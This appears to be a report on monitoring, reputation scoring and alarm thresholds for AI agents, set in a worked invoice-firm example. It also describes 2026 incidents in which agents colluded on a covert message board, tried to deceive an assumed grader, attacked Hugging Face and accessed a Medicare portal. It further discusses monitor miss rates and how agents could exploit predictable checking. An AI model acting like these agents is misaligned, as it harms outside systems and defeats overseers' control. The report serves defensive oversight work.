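| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
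|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Trained on bad advice | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Hinted at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| | Ordered to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Trained on bad advice | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | Hinted at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
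| | Ordered to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Trained on bad advice | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| | Hinted at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| | Ordered to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism is best in every row. EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 rows, and in 8 of those it used less computing on verification than Checked. Backfire comes first in five rows, all with agents that had been ordered to abuse the reports or given hints to do so, because such agents file many false reports and Backfire removes agents for false reports. But it also removes good agents for honest mistakes, and it did worse than chance with the trained chatbots. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect would be safest with EscRepVote.

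Some of the differences may be noise. In the setting from the table's first row, EscRepVote with k = 3 scored 2.76 with eight simulations, but 3.40 with four simulations in a separate test of different values of k. In that test, k = 3 was the best of four values in six of the nine settings, which is a weak reason to prefer it.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad. Their bad agents also didn't try to deceive the verifier, which a sophisticated attacker might do. The proofs cover only a single agent that lies at a constant rate, not one that watches its score and lies only when doing so won't get it removed, or several agents that coordinate. The penalty was always removal, and a temporary suspension might do less harm when the verifier is wrong.

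### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April, with connections to several widely used agent frameworks. Its tutorial, Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, describes a score from 0 to 1,000 with five weighted dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 25% | Results of policy checks |
| Security | 25% | Whether the agent stays within its boundaries |
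| Output quality | 20% | Whether the recipients accept the work |
| Use of resources | 15% | Whether the agent stays within its budget |
| Collaboration | 15% | Successful connections with other agents |

Each dimension is a moving average. A new signal between 0 and 1 counts for 10% and the previous value for 90%, so older signals gradually lose influence in this score too. An agent normally starts at 500. At 700 or above, the toolkit labels it "trusted", and at 900 or above, a "verified partner". Below 500 it issues warnings, and below 300 it automatically revokes the agent's standing. The operator can change these thresholds and the weights.

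The scoring has some awkward consequences if the total is simply the weighted sum. A perfect agent that breaks one policy loses 10% of its compliance value, which is 25 points out of 1,000. Policy compliance and security together make up half of the total, so an agent that broke a policy and left its boundaries every time, but worked efficiently, produced good output and collaborated well, would settle at 500, well above the revocation threshold.

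The toolkit also records every completed task as evidence of policy compliance. If the invoice firm logged a violation and then a completed payment for every run, the compliance value would settle around 0.5. With perfect scores on everything else, the agent would still total about 870 and count as trusted. To prevent this, the firm would have to wait until its monitor had cleared a run before recording the task as completed.

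Independently of the score, one component of the toolkit suspends an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 attempts to use a forbidden capability. Another can lower the score by 2 points for each hour without positive signals, and can pass part of a penalty on to agents that have worked with the offender. In the tutorial's example, one agent loses 50 points and an agent it worked with loses 7.5. Sharing penalties makes sense if faults spread between agents, but it also punishes a careful agent for receiving a bad message.

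The tutorial explains how to install and use these components but reports no test on real violations, so it gives no evidence that 300 is a better limit than 400 or that agents with high scores behave better later. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the toolkit doesn't connect actions that are allowed individually but harmful as a sequence, so two payments of 4,000 euros on an unapproved invoice would probably raise the score.

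### A score on a shared ledger

Companies that don't trust each other may not want any one of them to keep the scores. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skillsets on the Chain*, propose keeping them on a blockchain that a group of organisations runs together. Agents submit "skillsets", which are AI models or scripts that other agents can use, and a language model checks whether each one does what its description claims. For a model, it compares the claimed accuracy with the measured one. For a script, it checks each described feature against the code. The result is a skillset score between 0 and 1, which then updates the score of the agent that submitted it:

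```
new agent score = r × old agent score + (1 − r) × skillset score
```

With r = 0.9, an agent's perfect score falls to 0.9 after it submits one worthless skillset, and to 0.48 after seven in a row. If the score falls below a set threshold, a program on the blockchain can block the agent's key or confiscate credits the agent deposited beforehand. The ledger also rejects any single skillset whose own score is too low. This separate check is sensible because it keeps out a bad skillset even if its provider has an excellent record.

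Gao and colleagues tested the skillset checks. In one test, the language model correctly classified all 50 AI models, 40 of them honest and 10 built to deceive. In another, it agreed with human labels on 83.9% of 1,478 features from 171 real scripts, but its F1 score was only 0.50 for features that describe a script's behaviour. Gao and colleagues also showed that an agent could restore a damaged model from the stored copy, but they did not test whether the agent score identifies bad agents or whether revocation comes in time. Neither this design nor Microsoft's is backed by evidence from real violations by agents, so a firm that adopts either should treat its thresholds as guesses.

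### Should a good record earn lighter checking?

The tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit includes a sample policy that lets every agent with a score of 900 or more act without further conditions. The rule has the highest priority, so it overrides the others. The argument for such a rule is that checking takes time and money, and a firm that spends less on checking proven agents can spend more on checking new ones.

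Language models already do this among themselves. In a game by Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, four agents each hold one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part, and it can try the password whenever it likes. A wrong password kills the agent that tries it, but if nobody tries, the game eliminates someone at random. Three of the agents used the model under test and the fourth followed a script that made it reliable or unreliable. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with the same models without that memory:

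| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable partner | Reduction | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

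The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. These figures include checks on all teammates, so part of the reduction may reflect trust in the whole team. One failure in the first game mostly kept checks higher in later games, although Sonnet's average hardly differed. Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the scripted partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were four games apart. A formula that only counts violations would treat these cases alike.

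GPT-5.1 checked little and earned the most coins in all six scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and earned the least, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody tried a password. Chen concludes that requiring as many checks as possible is not a safety policy. That seems right where delay is dangerous, but the game was designed to make delay deadly. At the invoice firm, a late payment might cost a reminder fee, while a payment to a fraudster might cost 400,000 euros. The evidence is also thin, because each model had five runs with the reliable partner and the puzzles required only simple arithmetic.

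The gain from shifting attention can still be large. Suppose people at the firm can read 300 runs a day, worker-23 handles 9,000 invoices and a new configuration, worker-24, handles 1,000. If they divided their reading in proportion to volume, they would read 270 runs of worker-23 and 30 of worker-24. If worker-24 breaks a norm in 1% of its runs and readers recognise every violation, they would have a 26% chance of finding one that day. Reading 200 runs of worker-24 and 100 of worker-23 would raise that chance to 87%, but the chance of finding the same fault in worker-23 would fall from 93% to 63%.

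However, a score can support lighter checking only while some checking continues. If unread runs count as clean, the score rises without anyone checking the work, and the higher score then justifies even less checking. Unread runs should therefore change neither v nor f. A good record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in new conditions. Worker-23 may have paid 100,000 honest invoices correctly and still obey hidden instructions in the first invoice that contains them. And if an agent can tell when its work is likely to be checked, a predictable reduction in checking lets it misbehave when it is unlikely to be caught.

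The best compromise is to let the record influence only the checks that take up people's time. The program that checks N1 to N4 uses almost no resources per run, so no score should exempt an agent from it. People can read fewer runs from a proven configuration, provided they choose the runs at random and never read fewer than a fixed minimum. They should review every very large payment, because the possible loss depends on the amount and not on the score.

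The firm also has to decide in advance what action each score triggers. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. A Beta score with forgetting reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. But agents given trust scores without guidance on how to use them did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores. With guidance, trust scores raised the share of successful negotiations by up to 23 percentage points.

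### New names, many names and small favours

As on eBay, an agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. With a = 2 and b = 1, newcomers start at 2/3, so any agent with a lower score gains by doing this. Under the escalating formula, a newcomer falls to 1/3 after a single false report, so a liar would do best to change its name after every lie. The operator can remove the incentive by starting newcomers near zero, but honest newcomers then have to build up their scores. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this as an inherent social drawback of letting participants change names easily.

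At the invoice firm, every edit to the instructions creates a new configuration, so a trivial edit could erase a bad record. The firm can prevent this by putting part of the old record into the new prior. Suppose worker-23 has 990 clean runs and 10 violations, and its successor inherits a tenth of each. The successor starts with a = 2 + 99 and b = 1 + 1, which gives a score of 0.981. If it then has 5 violations in its first 100 runs, the score falls to 0.966. Had it inherited the full record, the score would be 0.985. The firm should carry over less of the record when it changes the model than when it corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions.

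An owner with many identities is mainly a problem in open markets. If the firm's coordinator could hire outside agents, it might look for one with many good reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities and has them endorse each other, which drowns out a genuine warning. Its main proposed remedy is to tie each identity to a human principal, so that endorsements from the same principal can be recognised and disregarded.

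This already happens on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating agents. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that the standard's contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January and cites a study in which one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) removed the feedback on Ethereum that seemed to come from such multiple identities. Among agents that offered a service and still had other feedback, the median score fell by 15.9 points. The inflation was greatest for the agents that looked most trustworthy, the ones a buyer would choose.

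A rating based on payments is harder to fake than one based on reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives ratings from chains of payments that start with providers the buyer already trusts. The paper used 66 million agent transactions worth 6.1 million dollars and simulated attackers against 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost the attackers 20% of what those buyers spent in total, and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating ratings from a standard method that relies on similar buyers. But the average transaction was about 9 cents, so even an unmanipulated rating is weak evidence of how a provider would handle 7,200 euros.

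An agent can also earn a high score on small tasks and then commit a large breach. Microsoft's toolkit lets an agent set a minimum score for any agent it deals with, and Microsoft's example sets it at 700. A new agent that starts with half marks on every dimension can reach 700 by completing 21 tasks, however trivial. Weighting each run by the amount of money involved helps only after the breach, when the score falls, because every earlier payment was correct.

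*AgentValve* points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer may put at risk. Limiting that amount works better than making the score more elaborate. For instance, the firm could require human approval for any payment more than twice the largest one the configuration has handled correctly under supervision. An agent could still raise its limit step by step, but each step would require a larger honest payment.

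### Copies are not independent witnesses

The Beta formula treats each run as independent evidence, but the instances of worker-23 share one model and one set of instructions. Suppose they would all ignore a warning in the register that a supplier's account has been closed, but no such warning has appeared yet. After 10,000 clean runs, the score is 0.9999. If the bank then closes the accounts of 300 suppliers, all 300 payments to them will go wrong.

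Statisticians correct for shared causes with an effective sample size. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of r, then n runs carry about as much information about the average as

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

independent ones. With r = 0.01, the 10,000 runs are worth 99, and the score becomes 101/102, or 0.990. The correlation is hard to estimate for faults that have not yet occurred, so the firm shouldn't take the corrected number too seriously. The formula does show that more of the same runs soon stop adding much: even a million of them would be worth only about 100.

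The same problem arises when instances judge each other. If ten instances of one model confirm that an eleventh was right to pay an invoice, the firm may have only one independent judgment. In a scheme like RepVote, ten copies of one model could together push up a rival's suspicion total, because the formula counts them as ten reporters. The remedy in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* covers identities that belong to one principal, but two companies that rent the same model can also share its blind spots. An operator should therefore give all reports from one underlying model the combined weight of one report, or not much more.

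The firm can keep separate compliance scores for different situations. If only 12 of worker-23's 10,000 clean runs involved a supplier that had recently changed its bank, worker-23's score for invoices from such suppliers is 14/15, or 0.933. People could then read every run of that kind and only a small sample of the routine ones.

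## Setting alarms and testing whether they work

A monitor that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the firm's 10,000 daily runs contain a violation. The monitor flags 95% of the violating runs (its detection rate) and 1% of the compliant ones (its false alarm rate). Fewer than one in eleven of its alerts are then real:

```
real alerts     0.95 × 10      =   9.5
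false alarms    0.01 × 9,990   =  99.9
precision       9.5 / 109.4    =  8.7%
```

A reviewer therefore has to check about 109 alerts a day to find nine or ten violations. Reviewing an alert takes longer than reading a run, because the reviewer may have to look up the order or call the supplier. At ten minutes per alert, the reviews take about 18 hours a day.

Precision is low because there are 999 compliant runs for every violating one. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, but reducing false alarms does:

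| Change | Real alerts | False alarms | Precision | Review per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 18.2 hours |
| Detection rate of 100% | 10.0 | 99.9 | 9% | 18.3 hours |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% | 3.2 hours |
| Second, independent check | 8.6 | 5.0 | 63% | 2.3 hours |

In the last row, a second check examines only the monitor's alerts and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. As a result, the firm misses about one more violation a day. The gain in precision depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If half of the false alarms come from a problem that causes errors in both checks, such as a lost approval entry, about 52 false alarms remain and precision is 14%.

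Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that when intrusions into a computer system are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector's false alarm rate is very low. He imagined a small installation that writes a million audit records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the other records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson acknowledged that these frequencies were assumptions, but the argument only requires that intrusions are rare.

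Axelsson counted audit records, but the invoice firm counts runs, and the false alarm rate depends on which unit is used. If the monitor judged each of a worker's twelve steps separately, with a 1% false alarm rate per step and independent errors, it would flag 11% of compliant runs, or about 1,100 a day.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a second check. Claude Code is a coding agent that by default asks its user to approve commands. In auto mode, a language model decides instead. In the first stage it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. In the second it reasons at length about the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of misses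 from 6.6% to 17%. Both stages read the same text with a different final instruction, so they are far from independent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A monitor at the invoice firm could make the same mistake by treating approval of one invoice as approval of the next.

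### What false alarms do to reviewers

Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore all alarms if a large share of them were false, even if there were few enough to investigate. He cited a 1940s US Marine Corps training manual that advises getting past alarm systems in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code. The research vendor running it replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

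Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people whose job is to review alerts would probably do better than they did. Still, the decline over a session should concern a firm that gives one person 109 alerts a day. If the monitor flags 95% of violations and reviewers recognise 60% of those, the firm catches only 57% of violations.

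### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors can score how suspicious a run is instead of returning a yes or no. A run that scores above a set threshold triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring them all makes the system useless.

Suppose that each alert costs the firm 20 euros, for ten minutes of a reviewer's time and the delay to the payment. Tests on labelled runs have given these rates:

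| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alerts per day | Hours of review | Cost per extra violation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 6 | 1 | 24 euros |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 18 | 3 | 80 euros |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 109 | 18 | 1,200 euros |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 509 | 85 | 20,000 euros |

The last column compares each threshold with the one above it. Going from high to medium, for example, adds 91 alerts, which cost about 1,800 euros and catch 1.5 more violations. Medium is the best choice if a missed violation costs the firm 2,000 euros on average, but high is better if it costs 500 euros.

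The firm also needs enough reviewers. Suppose its reviewers have only six hours a day in total for alerts, enough to check 36. At the medium threshold, if they took alerts in order of arrival, they would check a third of them and find about three violations. At the high threshold, they would find eight in three hours. The firm could keep the medium threshold if reviewers started with the most suspicious runs. Or it could hire more reviewers, which would cost an extra 1,800 euros a day but prevent losses of 3,000 euros.

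A single threshold for all payments would be wasteful because the possible loss varies. If each alert costs 20 euros and a review would prevent the whole loss, a payment of 900 euros deserves a review when the probability of a violation exceeds 2.2%. For a payment of 400,000 euros, the threshold is 0.005%, so people should review practically every such payment. These thresholds work only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate. The firm can test them by checking whether about one in ten of the runs rated at 10% are really violations.

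### A ladder of responses

An alert can lead to anything from a note in a file to a complete stop:

| Response | Example | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | A worker needs forty steps for a handwritten invoice | The monitor | Before the next update of the baseline |
| Sample for review | A new supplier bills 4,900 euros for "consulting" | The monitor selects the run and an accountant judges it | The same day, while the bank may still be able to recall the transfer |
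| Hold the action | A payment of 7,200 euros has no approval on file | The payment gateway holds it and the approver releases it | Before the transfer leaves |
| Pause the run | A worker looks for a way around a refusal | The monitor pauses it and a reviewer resumes it | Before the next tool call, so within seconds |
| Withdraw permissions | A worker pays into an account outside the register | A program withdraws them and the head of accounts payable restores them | Within a minute, before many other workers pay |
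| Stop the configuration | Workers start hundreds of copies of themselves | The head of accounts payable, or a deputy after ten minutes without an answer | Within minutes |

If invoices arrive evenly around the clock, about seven runs start every minute. A worker pays about two minutes after it starts. A person who reads the alert an hour later can't stop that payment, and another 417 runs have started by then. Programs therefore have to take the urgent steps, and people can decide afterwards whether to undo them.

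*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a similar division at Google, where delayed review is enough for low-risk, reversible actions but particularly dangerous ones must be blocked before they take effect. After models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

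Drastic responses require higher precision. Suppose stopping worker-23 for an hour costs 5,000 euros in delays and prevents a loss of 20,000 euros if the alarm is real. Stopping it is then worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 25% chance of being real. An alarm from the original monitor has only a 9% chance, but at the lower false alarm rate the chance rises to 49%, which is enough to justify stopping the worker.

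Mild responses make false alarms easier to tolerate. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming independent errors. Ending the session after every block would make the product nearly useless for long tasks. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

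The firm should also decide who may dismiss an alert. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so some of those environments stayed in use for too long. The head of accounts payable would have a reason to dismiss alerts that delay payments. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal, and having a second person recheck a few dismissals every week, would reduce this risk.

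### Planting violations

To test the arrangement, the firm can plant violations and count how many it catches. It might create a fictitious supplier whose bank account belongs to the firm and tell a test worker to pay that supplier without approval. Editing a copy of an old trace takes less effort but doesn't test whether the software would have logged the violation. Planting two cases a day gives 60 in a month without overloading the reviewers, who shouldn't know which cases are planted. The firm has to leave these runs out of the score and the baseline.

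If the firm catches all 60 planted cases, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for the 300 unflagged runs (0.95 to the power of 60 is 4.6%). Dividing 3 by the number of planted cases approximates this upper limit.

| Planted | Missed | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
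| 300 | 0 | 1% |

If the firm divides its 60 cases equally among its four norms, each norm gets 15 cases, so the row for 15 applies. Even if all 15 are caught, the miss rate for that norm could still be as high as 18%.

The firm should count how many cases get through each stage. Suppose that all 60 cases appear in the log, the monitor flags 57, the second check passes on 54, reviewers recognise 45 and the response comes in time for 40. The monitor caught 95% of the cases, but the firm stopped only 67%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how many of these attacks reach a person. Later filters can discard flagged attacks before anyone reviews them. The paper recommends that companies publish the share of attacks that reach human review, along with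 the share of all model outputs that they monitor. Anthropic also had to correct its description of an earlier test in the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which clarifies that the attack tests covered one key component of the monitoring system and not the whole system.

Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 17% of 52 real cases. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but even 9% is above 5.7%. The two sets contained different kinds of misconduct, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with planting. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because whoever plants a violation starts with a fault in mind, often one that the monitor's designers also had in mind, while a real violation may look like sensible work that goes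 slightly too far.

Planted cases can also be made harder to catch. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, designed attacks to get past auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The invoice firm should likewise have someone outside the monitoring team write some of the planted cases. It should also plant altered versions of its own past violations.

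### Switching off the log

Planted violations test whether the monitor responds to the traces it receives. In a log outage drill, the firm deliberately cuts off the logs to find out whether anyone notices. Without a drill, the firm can mistake an outage for an improvement, because a monitor that receives no traces raises no alerts.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own report, explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of their warnings. As a result, text that the filters would have flagged never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

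The invoice firm could run the drill on a small group of workers in a test environment, stopping their log for ten minutes without telling the people on duty, who should find out within minutes that entries are missing. The monitor should mark the affected runs as "inconclusive" instead of "complied", and the gateway should hold large payments until the log is back.

An alarm that goes off when no starts are logged is easy to build. With an average of seven starts a minute, about one minute in a thousand has none by chance, so an alarm set to go off after one minute would give one or two false alarms a day. Two minutes without a start would almost never happen by chance. This alarm would not detect a fault that loses only one entry in ten, so the firm still needs the daily comparison with the bank and the payment gateway.

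### Whether monitoring works at scale

Srikumar and Nguyen (July 2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring as many agents as companies now use. They also see the stakes rising, and report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

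They give four reasons, using the example of a bank whose agents check new clients:

- **Logging:** Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and message becomes too expensive.
- **Automated review:** Checking in real time takes computing power. They report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations could add over 20% to the cost of running a model.
- **Human attention:** They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres. A reviewer at the bank also needs the expertise to distinguish a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.
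- **Scattered records:** The data is spread across several companies that don't share it.

The logging argument is the weakest for a firm like the one in the example, which can store six months of full text for the price of a restaurant meal each month. Automated review costs more. If a run's full text is 150,000 tokens and a model charges one dollar per million tokens, reading all 10,000 runs costs 1,500 dollars a day. Reading only the metadata, at 10,000 tokens per run, and then the full text of the most suspicious 5% would cost 175 dollars, but the monitor would miss any violation that leaves no sign in the metadata.

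Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend that companies monitor agents according to risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more attention than one that summarises meetings. They report that Anthropic reduced the extra compute its classifiers need from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what looked suspicious. This is encouraging, but those classifiers look for policy violations in a model's output, and judging an agent's whole run is probably harder.

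The burnout figure is weak evidence about monitoring, because people can be exhausted for many reasons and still notice violations. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is more relevant, and it also supports their claim that human attention is scarce.

Large developers report monitoring on a scale that seems to contradict the article's title. OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in five months. Shah and Flynn write that Google has used a prototype to analyse a million coding-agent tasks after they finished. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that almost no other developer could match in scale.

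Monitoring coverage is uneven, however. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, one monitor read 25% of the impactful tool calls by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic. At 0.2%, if ten calls show a fault, the monitor has a 2% chance of reading at least one of them. The security incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in this thinly sampled traffic, according to the commentary. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It also writes that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

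Anthropic's staff review only about 50 runs a week, fewer than the alerts the invoice firm gets in a single day (109). This keeps the workload small, but whether reviewers see the runs with problems depends almost entirely on the filters that choose those 50.

The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. The developers have shown that models can read agents' runs by the million, so the article's title is too strong if it means this is impossible. But they mostly monitor their own agents on their own systems, often after the fact, with their own models and specialised staff. Srikumar and Nguyen are concerned with banks and hospitals, which need to intervene in time and have fewer of these advantages. The developers' reports are also little help with scattered records. A bank whose agent uses an outside service to verify identities can monitor that part of the work only if the service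 agrees to share its log.

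## How quickly departures came to light in 2026

In four incidents between April and July 2026, AI agents acted against outside systems or people without authorisation. The organisations running the agents took between three days and about three months to notice.

| Incident | Date of the act | Date the operator noticed | Who noticed | From which record | Date it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
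| OpenAI agents attack the company Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A security alert on 19 July, then files the agents had stored on an outside service | 20 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | OpenAI, in a review | Records of earlier training and test runs | 10 September |
| Test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | Outgoing network traffic | |
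| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review | Transcripts of test runs | 27 July |

Most of these dates come from the operators. The date of the Medicare access comes from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). AISI notified GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, before publishing its account, but doesn't give the date of the notification.

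Monitors that read agents' traces did not raise the first alarm in any of the four cases. General security monitoring exposed two of them. OpenAI and Anthropic found the other two when they reviewed old runs after the attack on Hugging Face, so without that attack both might still be unknown. The four delays are a poor guide to the usual delay because they exclude departures that are still undiscovered.

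### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack software. The research model, which was trained to be very persistent, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. Every agent worked in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents could install software packages from a shared store called Artifactory.

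According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, the tasks included 198 that no model has solved, and some are probably impossible. Agents given such tasks started looking for other ways to pass.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On the evening of 8 July, an agent began leaving messages in the package store by creating folders whose names were the messages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this message board and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

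The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed that a program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get past the program by deception, though as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. Their attempts led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues about the scoring.

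On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose secret data and then run commands. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR thinks they joined because they expected the attack to help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

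OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many agents already had a correct answer or believed their task had no legitimate solution. A monitor that checked only for copied answers would probably have missed most of the activity on the board.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. If the two companies had compared their records on 17 July,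 they might have made the connection then.

### Three alerts and a monitor that was watching something else

OpenAI's security monitoring was running throughout, and it raised three relevant alerts.

| Date | What set off the alert | What the responders did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | They traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but let the test continue |
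| 5 July | The package store had crashed under the agents' activity | They found an unauthorised administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Accounts belonging to the store made unusual requests | They began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |

The first two alerts came before the attack, so the failure was mainly in the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

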